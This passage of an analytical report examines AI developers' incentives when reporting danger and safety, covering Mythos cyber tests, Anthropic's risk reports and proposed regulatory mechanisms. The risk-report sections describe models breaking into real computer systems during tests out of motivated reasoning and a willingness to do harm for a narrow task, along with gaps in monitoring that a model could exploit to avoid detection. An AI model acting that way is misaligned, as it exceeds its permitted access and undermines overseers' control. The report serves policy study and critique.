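| Report or target | What outsiders could observe | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sales goals | Actual sales, often every day | What the employee could have sold |
| Network spending forecasts | Actual spending, after several years | What an efficient company would have needed |
| Banks' value at risk | The profit or loss on each trading day | The true odds of a large loss on a given day |
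| Self-reported pollution | Violations that inspectors found | Violations that nobody found |

Bank reports were the easiest to test because each trading day provides a new comparison between forecast and outcome, so a supervisor can detect a serious bias within about a year. Ofgem had one forecast from each company every five to eight years, and when a company spent less than forecast, Ofgem could not tell whether it had padded the forecast or become more efficient. Yet the banks with the strongest motive still understated their risk. If the consequences arrive next year, frequent checks do little to deter a company that needs relief this quarter.

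Pollution inspectors can prove that a silent company broke the rules by finding a single illegal discharge, without knowing how clean the plant could have been. The discharge may be hard to find, but more inspections can help. More observation would not have helped CCU in the same way, because it already knew what each employee sold every day. It learned that some employees could have been selling much more only when it changed how it set goals and their sales rose.

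A developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability is most like a salesperson's claim that customers will not buy any more, since outsiders can see only the result. A claim that safeguards stop 99% of attacks is closer to a bank's value-at-risk estimate, since testers can attack the model repeatedly and count the failures. The count is reliable only if the test attacks resemble those criminals will use. Banks had less of this problem because they were tested against actual market results and could not choose which days to include.

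## What AI developers' reports have shown so far

During 2026, outsiders tested or reviewed several prominent claims by AI developers, some about danger and some about safety. Readers can compare these findings with the companies' reports and governments' responses, but establishing what a company's staff believed when they wrote a report is much harder.

### Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview

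On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap forward in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could secure their software first. The announcement could attract customers as well as alarm officials.

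In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed that the threat was less serious than Anthropic claimed. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who said that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and did not know under what conditions it had found the flaws or how much people had helped it. Another friend argued that without government oversight, nobody could separate real concern from fear used as marketing. Readers in Fischer and Verrecchia's model face the same difficulty when they do not know how much a developer gains from being believed.

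Outside testers supplied some of the missing evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

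The institute noted that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two halves of Anthropic's claim separately. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into one index. Scores had followed a steady upward trend since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so on the index alone, Mythos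 Preview's jump above the trend is more certain than its lead over GPT-5.5.

Epoch attributed some sceptics' claim that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal partly to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing members received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to tell the models apart, because both scored near the maximum. The AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but the April version later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had taken the first failure as proof of a limit would have underestimated the model.

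Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

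Security fixes to the Firefox browser show how hard it is to separate a model's contribution from that of the people and tools around it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that these fixes rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, when Anthropic's staff were searching with Claude Opus 4.6, and then to 423 in April. Wiblin thought that the new model, Mythos Preview, and the system built around it had both made a large difference. The models differed much more sharply in exploiting flaws in one version of Firefox, where Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.

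Anthropic's claim held up well for exploiting flaws but remained uncertain for finding them. Some of the exaggeration came from other people. In April, Wiblin told viewers that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth, but later withdrew the claim because Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Readers who trusted Anthropic's report less because of such coverage would have been correcting for someone else's exaggeration.

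Anthropic also gave readers a way to check some claims later. It could not safely describe unrepaired flaws, so it published a cryptographic hash of each description. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but in practice no one can find a different text that produces the same string. Once a flaw has been repaired, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can confirm that the company had written it by April. Readers would notice if many of the descriptions never appeared, so their absence would be easier to interpret than a missing test score. But a hash cannot show how much human help the model had, or whether an older model would have found the same flaw.

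### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

The dispute over Mythos is part of a larger one. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what they had to gain. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts thought they wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from existing harms, such as military uses of AI.

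In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the industry has controlled the terms of the debate by presenting its technology as too advanced for outsiders to understand, and that it now seems to believe its own story. On this view, a company's warning can be sincere and still serve its interests.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replies to the charge that AI companies warn of danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander considers all three accusations clearly false, partly because experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at large AI conferences, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.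 Other experts have left AI companies, some at great financial cost, to warn about the danger.

Alexander also points out that the executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared a race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. Alexander adds that these statements would be very foolish as corporate plots.

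This is strong evidence that the executives did not invent the danger to sell products. It is much weaker evidence that a company describes a particular model accurately. People who have worried about AI for years can still exaggerate what this year's model does, or choose a convenient moment to publish a warning. The survey covered the future of AI, not any company's test results. The critics' evidence about timing is also weak, because companies would probably issue more warnings as their models improved, whether or not a share sale was coming.

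As in Kartik's model, a warning is more informative if it involves a sacrifice by the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists several such sacrifices, including strict filters on biology questions and the delay of Mythos. Amodei concedes that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

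Some officials have dismissed the warnings almost entirely. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". If officials responded to every report this way, a developer would gain nothing in Washington by distinguishing serious dangers from minor ones. But the administration took strong action over particular models in June, so its disbelief seems to apply mainly to general predictions.

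### Claims that the risk is low

Claims of low risk are a more direct test of the ratchet effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report covers models that existed by mid-July, including some that only staff used. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low because the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, unknown and severe misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit much of the harm that misaligned models tried to do.

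Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or on how it trained the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

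The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and some of the examples Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest sign in the AI record of the selective reporting that Milgrom described. It does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead, although the effect on the public was the same whatever the motive. The company may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since descriptions of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker or a model trying to avoid detection.

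Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, although it removed none and the reviewers changed no conclusions. A company with a veto can still bias the public record, because readers never learn of the reviews it blocks. But METR was able to publish severe criticism, which suggests that Anthropic did not use its veto that way here.

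Anthropic also published many unfavourable facts about itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that one of the classifiers it relied on against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A company that only wanted to appear safe would probably have left these out. Outside criticism may have encouraged the candour. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that another risk, from AI that automates research, was very low.

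Anthropic's incident reports show that a developer can publish an incomplete account by mistake. On July 30 the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed a set of them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, and then found a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

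Anthropic's explanation of these incidents is harder to excuse as an oversight. In a letter to Congress, it attributed them to a badly configured test environment, not to misaligned goals in the model. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to poor security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The letter gave lawmakers a milder explanation than the one on the company's website. That fits the incentive to play down risk to people who write the rules, although the company may also have changed its mind as it investigated.

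### Changing the threshold

A company can also make a model look less dangerous by changing what counts as dangerous. Google's safety framework sets capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". Google revised the framework in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Julian Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared the versions before and after the revision.

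The older version set one cybersecurity threshold at significant help with major attacks that cut their cost tenfold or more. The newer version sets it at help that would lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google also changed the test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges from the old set, compared with 6 for earlier Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 in a new and harder set. Watchorn and Frederiksen conclude that a model that may have crossed the threshold under the old rules did not cross it under the new ones.

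Google explained that the old challenges would soon be too easy to measure further progress. The scores support this, since a model that scores 11 out of 12 has little room left to improve on that test. Outsiders could make the comparison only because Google also published the old score. But a score of zero gives little information about how close a model is to the new threshold. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar tasks, a model that could solve a fifth of them would still fail all 13 about one time in 18.

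A regulator could learn more by requiring a company that changes a threshold to apply both the old and the new one to the next model it releases. If the model crosses only the old one, the company would have to explain why that level of ability no longer calls for extra safeguards.

Anthropic has also changed its rules. The August report lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company had already dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised that change, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Both may have a point, because a company that wrote its rules before it understood the technology needs to revise them, but it will be most inclined to do so when a rule is about to become burdensome.

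The wording of a report also matters when a model is near a threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of the same report it considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR later judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording left out doubts that would have mattered to a regulator.

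### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

If developers shape reports to suit their audience, a company should emphasise its progress more to investors than in its safety reports. Google DeepMind seemed to do this in the autumn of 2026. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it overall. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that month that the company credited Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment.

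On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the Financial Times a more exciting account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design and train its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google's parent company had recently lost about half a trillion dollars in market value in a single day because investors were worried about its spending on AI. They would have welcomed evidence that the spending was producing faster progress.

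The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that the interview never quotes Kavukcuoglu saying "recursive self-improvement", which was the newspaper's summary, and gives no figure for how much it helped. Progress may also have sped up between the two accounts, since the October report accompanied Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, while the interview also covered three models that Google released over the following five weeks.

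AI can also help a lot with one task but barely affect the whole project. In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's software 23% faster, but this shortened training by only about 1%, which implies that the part accounted for roughly a twentieth of training time. The share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September, but researchers still had to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. If the work was getting harder, AI could also be a major reason that progress kept its usual pace.

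These explanations do not account for one difference between the report and the interview. In explaining why the recent models improved, the report emphasised computing power and investment, while the interview emphasised AI's own contribution. A difference in this direction is what we would expect from the incentives, but a single pair of statements, one of them paraphrased by a journalist, is suggestive at most. A stronger test would compare many such pairs from several companies and ask each company to use the same measure of research speed for both audiences.

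### Government action after disclosures

The ratchet effect can occur only if developers expect to face burdens for reporting candidly. They could have learned to expect this from two episodes in 2026.

Anthropic described the dangers of Mythos Preview on April 7. On June 9, it launched Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the October analysis in Lawfare. Both models returned on July 1.

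The timing links the action more closely to the June launch than to the April warning. Glasswing members kept using Mythos Preview through April and May, when officials already knew what Anthropic had said about it. The withdrawal came three days after a model of that class went on general sale. Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive technology, especially abroad, so the formal basis for the action was access to the models, not the content of a report. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests officials were responding to powerful models in general rather than singling out the company that had been most vocal about danger.

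The government also had other sources of information, since a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already tests some companies' models. Silence therefore might not have protected Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's warnings may have made officials more alert, and nobody can observe what officials would have done otherwise. Other developers might become more guarded simply because they believe the warnings led to the withdrawal.

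Disclosure and government action are more closely connected in the second episode. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the US government before telling the public. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

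The agency probably made its request because of what the companies had told the government. But this is a weak example of a ratchet. A request is easier to refuse than an export control, and the reported terms suggest that the agency wanted to keep dangerous methods secret, which would be reasonable however it had learned of them. Staying silent would not have served either company well. They found weaknesses separately, so if one had said nothing, the government could still have learned of the danger from the other. Both also depend on secure communications and have sped up their own switch to newer encryption standards. A developer would have less reason to report a danger that affected it less and that no rival was likely to find.

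### How much of the pattern has appeared

Discounting is the best-documented part of the pattern. Prominent readers, including the president, have publicly discounted developers' claims, and some of them discounted the claims about Mythos too much. There is little evidence that this has pushed honest developers to exaggerate. Anthropic responded to doubts about Mythos with hashes and outside tests, which made its claims easier to check.

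Developers have also revised their thresholds shortly before or after a model approached them, Anthropic's public account of its monitoring looked better than its internal one, and governments have imposed restrictions after disclosures. The duties developers expected to face plausibly influenced the first two, and candour plausibly contributed to the third. But each has another explanation that fits about as well, such as outdated tests, security or the release of a powerful model.

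No public evidence shows that an AI developer deliberately understated what a model could do in order to avoid harder demands later. Such understatement is the central prediction of the ratchet models, but it would leave little trace if it succeeded. At the drinks company CCU, concealment came to light only after the rules changed. The government actions of June and December give researchers a similar chance to detect it in AI. They could compare what developers published about cyber abilities before and after each action, and check whether outside testers began to find more abilities that the developers had left out.

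## Regulatory mechanisms modelled for AI developers

Since 2023, economists, legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed several ways to regulate AI developers that know more about their models than the state does. Some use menus or payment rules to get developers to reveal what they know, while others rely on tests or private inspectors. The evidence for these proposals consists mainly of proofs, simulations and analogies with other industries, so how well they would work depends largely on whether their assumptions fit AI.

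### A choice between an auditor and strict liability

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, published in March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argued that regulators usually cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour. He proposed that the regulator publish two tracks and let each company pick one before any audits or accidents occur. A company could open its systems fully to a certified auditor and face only light rules, or keep them closed and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm its AI causes, even if it was careful. Fryer expects safe companies to pick the auditor and risky ones to pick liability, so the regulator could tell them apart by their choices.

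Suppose a disaster would do $1 billion of damage. A safe firm has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a risky firm has a 5% chance, so under strict liability their expected yearly costs are $10 million and $50 million. On the open track, the light rules and the audit cost $2 million, and a firm the auditor judges dangerous loses another $100 million in fines and lost sales. The table gives each firm's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, with three auditors of differing accuracy.

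| | Liability track | Open track, accurate auditor | Open track, auditor who misses more | Open track, auditor with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risky firms caught | – | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Share of safe firms wrongly flagged | – | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| **Safe firm's cost** | 10 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| **Risky firm's cost** | 50 | 92 | 42 | 92 |

With the accurate auditor, the safe firm chooses the open track and the risky firm chooses liability, as Fryer intends. If the auditor catches only 40% of risky firms, both firms choose the open track. If it wrongly flags 10% of safe firms, both choose liability. In this example, each firm chooses the intended track only if the auditor catches more than 48% of risky firms and wrongly flags fewer than 8% of safe ones. Nobody knows whether auditors could meet either standard, because the science of testing frontier models isn't settled.

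The liability track also depends on firms being able to pay. If neither firm could pay more than $300 million, expected liability would fall to $3 million for the safer firm and $15 million for the risky one. Both would then choose liability even with the accurate auditor, and the risky firm would, on average, pay for less than a third of the harm it causes. Excessive liability causes problems too. Fryer reports working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, although the algorithms had produced more meritocratic results than human judgement alone.

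In the example, a company that does not know whether it is safe or risky chooses the accurate auditor if it thinks there is less than a 12.5% chance that it is risky. Its choice therefore reveals how safe it believes it is, which may differ from how safe it actually is. This is less of a problem on the open track, where the auditor would probably catch a risky company that believed it was safe.

The ratchet effect could undo the sorting of firms between tracks. The safe firm saves only $6 million by opening up to an auditor, so it would choose liability if it expected the auditor's findings to lead to later duties costing more than that. The tracks would therefore need a commitment about how the regulator will use those findings.

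### Licences that pay according to test evidence

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator can keep every non-compliant provider out of a market without driving away any compliant one. In their model, a provider knows how its system tends to perform in tests, while the regulator sees only a limited sample of results. The regulator sets a requirement and an entry fee, and offers a set of licences, each of which specifies the most the provider may earn for each possible test result. If the provider chooses to pay the fee, it picks a licence before the regulator runs the tests.

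Suppose a safeguard must block more than 90% of attacks, and the licence fee is $9 million. The licence lets the provider earn $10 million if the safeguard blocks one randomly chosen attack, and nothing if it fails. A provider that blocks 95% of attacks expects to earn $9.5 million, so it enters, while one that blocks 85% expects $8.5 million and stays out. No other punishment is needed, and the provider never owes anything beyond the fee it has already paid, which avoids the bankruptcy problem.

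Longer tests separate providers more sharply. In one version, the provider in effect bets on each result. It might choose a licence that starts at $9 million, rises by 5% for each attack blocked and falls by 45% for each failure. If its safeguard blocks 95 of 100 attacks, it may earn about $47 million, but if it blocks 90, only about $1.8 million. At the required success rate of 90%, the expected gains and losses from each bet cancel out, so a provider whose true rate is at or below 90% cannot expect to profit.

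Singh and colleagues proved that licences can sort providers perfectly only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed and convex set. An evidence distribution gives the probability that a system produces each possible test result. Convex means that any random mixture of two failing systems must also fail. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. A rule that requires more than 90% can therefore work, but one that requires at least 90% cannot, because any licence that was profitable at exactly 90% would also be profitable just below it.

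A checklist can violate the condition even when each item on it is sound. For example, a checklist might require a system to score above 60% on two tests, one for refusing dangerous requests and one for answering harmless ones.

| System | Refuses dangerous requests | Answers harmless requests | Meets both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 90% | 50% | No |
| Model H | 50% | 90% | No |
| A coin toss between G and H at each question | 70% | 70% | Yes |

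If two models both fail the refusal test, any mixture of them fails it too. But G and H fail different tests, so a mixture that picks between them by coin toss can pass both. If the licence pays on one question drawn at random from either test, this mixture earns the average of what G and H would earn, so it can be profitable only if at least one of them is too. The same is true of a single model that scores 70% on both tests, because its results look identical to the mixture's. The regulator must therefore either admit a failing model or turn away a passing one.

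If the regulator based payment on a long record of questions, it could calculate both scores and reject G and H, but it still could not tell the honest model from a coin toss between G and H. Singh and colleagues treat such mixing as a way around the rules that improves neither model. This is debatable, because if customers are served by the same coin toss, the service they get does meet both standards.

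They suggest two ways to restore the condition, and both have drawbacks. The regulator could reject every result that a mixture of failing models might produce. Mixing a model that scores 100% and 60% with one that scores 60% and 100% would give 80% on both tests, so a passing model's two scores would have to add up to more than 160%. The regulator would then have to reject a model that scored 79% on each test. Alternatively, the regulator could require an average above 70%, which would admit a model that scored 95% on one test and 50% on the other.

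In an experiment, Singh and colleagues applied licences to models that classify pictures of birds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a provider whose model relied on the background did not earn back its fee, while one whose training method reduced that reliance reached the cap.

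The assumption least likely to hold for AI is that providers know their own evidence distribution. An overconfident provider would enter and lose its fee, while an overcautious one would stay out. The regulator would also need the power to limit what a provider earns, which goes well beyond the reporting duties in California and New York.

### An auction for safer models

Under a fixed threshold, a developer gains nothing by making its model safer than the rules require. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2026) proposes a bonus for developers that do more. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and announces a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer privately knows how much it would gain from releasing its model and from winning the bonus. It decides how much to spend on compliance and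 submits the model. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum, pairs the rest at random and gives the bonus to the more compliant model in each pair. This is an all-pay auction, because losing developers cannot recover what they spent.

Let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value of the bonus to a developer, and F(v) the share of competing developers that value it at less than v. The developer does best by spending

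p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

If these values are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, the formula becomes p + v²/20, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the bonus at $10 million then spends $5 million more than the minimum, and one that values it at $4 million spends $0.8 million more. On average, developers spend about $1.7 million more than the minimum, and the bonus is worth about $3.3 million per developer, counting both winners and losers. If the bonus costs the government as much as it is worth to the winners, the government pays about $2 for each extra dollar of safety spending.

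Without the bonus, every participating developer spends exactly p. In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, the auction raised spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%. The simulations used assumptions about how much developers value release and the bonus, rather than data on real companies.

The weakest assumption is that the regulator can measure compliance reliably. Bornstein and colleagues assume that developers and the regulator test on the same kind of data, and that more spending always increases compliance. They checked the link between spending and compliance using image classifiers. When they raised a minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Dangerous abilities are harder to measure, and a developer could spend the money on tuning its model to the regulator's test.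 The paper leaves realistic evaluation to future work and suggests that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers truthful. The auction can therefore reward safety once someone can measure it, but it does little to make reports accurate.

Bornstein and colleagues also consider repeated auctions, in which a developer can resubmit an improved model. They find that the same spending formula applies, but the developers in their model do not expect good results to lead the regulator to raise the minimum. Yet they warn that the current minimum may later be too low, so a regulator would have reason to raise it after seeing what developers can achieve.

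Suppose there are five developers, and each year the regulator permanently raises the required spending by the average amount they spent above it. If one developer spends an extra $1 million, its own requirement rises by $200,000. If it has to meet the requirement again with each year's model, that increase costs it $2 million in today's money at 10% interest. Each extra dollar then costs $3 in total instead of $1, so developers would cut their spending above the minimum by two thirds.

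### Testing on a limited number of users

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that may sincerely underestimate the harm its product will do. The model also has a regulator and a population of potential users, and it runs for two periods. The developer's belief about the harm is private and at least as optimistic as society's. In the first period, the regulator limits how many people may use the product. This trial may produce public evidence about the harm, and the regulator then either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

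Liability works badly when the developer is too optimistic about harm. Suppose a product is worth $10 to each user, but society expects it to do $12 of harm to other people per user, so it should stay off the market. A developer that expects only $4 of harm expects to pay only $4 in damages, so it releases the product anyway.

A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm would prevent that release, but it would not produce the right amount of testing. Optimistic developers expect tests to go well, so they want to test on more people. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimists more, if it could observe their beliefs. If it relied on developers' own reports, they would overstate the risk by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are, whereas the ratchet effect usually leads developers to understate it.

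Limiting the size of the trial avoids this problem. Suppose that a trial on 100,000 of a million potential users would certainly reveal the harm, and a trial on 25,000 would do so half the time. If the regulator values the information, per potential user, at 10% of the loss from exposing one more person now, the best trial has 25,000 users. A developer that puts this ratio at 16% would want 64,000. Because every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, all of them will use the full 25,000 places, and the regulator gets the trial it wants without having to ask developers what they believe.

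The regulator makes no promise about what it will do with the results. In the ratchet models, the lack of a promise would give the developer a reason to hide information. Here it is harmless, because everyone sees the results and the developer cannot alter them. The developer also benefits from producing evidence, since a product that initially looked too dangerous stays off the market unless the trial shows otherwise.

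Developers can influence a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview as a real example of such testing, but Anthropic chose which organisations took part. A developer that selected the users or ran the measurements would have a strong reason to make the results look good. A small trial can also miss rare dangers. If a model helps one user in a million to cause a disaster, a trial with 25,000 users has about a 2.5% chance of including such a user.

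The two-stage policy also works only if a release can be reversed. A company can switch off its own service, but it cannot recall a model that someone has copied, or undo a disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend allowing an irreversible release only when its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, so the regulator must rely on its initial estimate.

According to the paper, liability can work well if developers know much more than the regulator, the two do not disagree much about the risks, and courts can make developers pay. But if damages cannot exceed a developer's sales revenue, liability fails even when everyone agrees about the risk, while testing and approval still work. Insurance might fill the gap, but the paper notes that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

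### Private regulators and how to pay them

A government may lack the staff to run such tests. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve them. Developers could switch regulators. The government would audit the regulators' results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

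Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of Anthropic, describe how this might work for biological weapons. A group of experts would license companies that test models by trying to get dangerous help from them. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its methods justify high confidence that a model does not make it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to produce certain toxins. Every frontier developer would have to hire a licensed company. The experts would refine the standard as they learned more.

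A private regulator that depends on developers for its income may compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, but acknowledge that such oversight can fail badly, as it did with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. They see an advantage in a government overseeing five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but there may be hardly more frontier AI companies than regulators.

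Hadfield and Clark propose an institutional design but do not model it formally. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled an earlier version of the design and found that its success depends on how the government pays the private regulators. In their model, the government cannot see how good each regulator is. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. AI companies observe that decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely.

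Under a "bounty" rule, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" rule, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. In the main example, the government pays 1.2. Good detection costs 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax regulator catches nobody. The table gives each regulator's expected profit.

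| How companies behave | Strict regulator, bounty | Lax regulator, bounty | Strict regulator, vigilant | Lax regulator, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a strict regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row describes companies that adapt their behaviour to the regulator they face. Under the bounty rule, a strict regulator makes these companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and doesn't recover its investment. Regulators therefore become lax and the companies become unsafe. Under the vigilant rule, regulators keep their payment only if they are strict. Bova and colleagues add that bounties might tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate unsafe behaviour.

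The payment has to cover the extra cost of good detection, and it must be larger if lax regulators sometimes catch unsafe companies. In the example, it would have to exceed 1.33 if lax regulators caught half of these companies. But if the payment is too large, regulators stay strict even where the risks are low, which slows useful work.

The vigilant rule does not keep standards high permanently. Once companies behave safely whatever the regulator does, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a strict one 0.2. Some regulators then stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return. Bova and colleagues find this cycle in simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy whichever strategies earn the most. A handful of frontier developers with lawyers and policy staff would probably plan further ahead than the simulated companies.

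The weakest assumption is that the government eventually discovers what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need its own monitoring for this. If it learned of a failure only from a disaster, taking back the payment would come too late.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Must the developer know its type? | Can anyone check the outcome before harm occurs? | Must the firm be able to pay for the harm? | Does the result survive repeated use? |
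|---|---|---|---|---|
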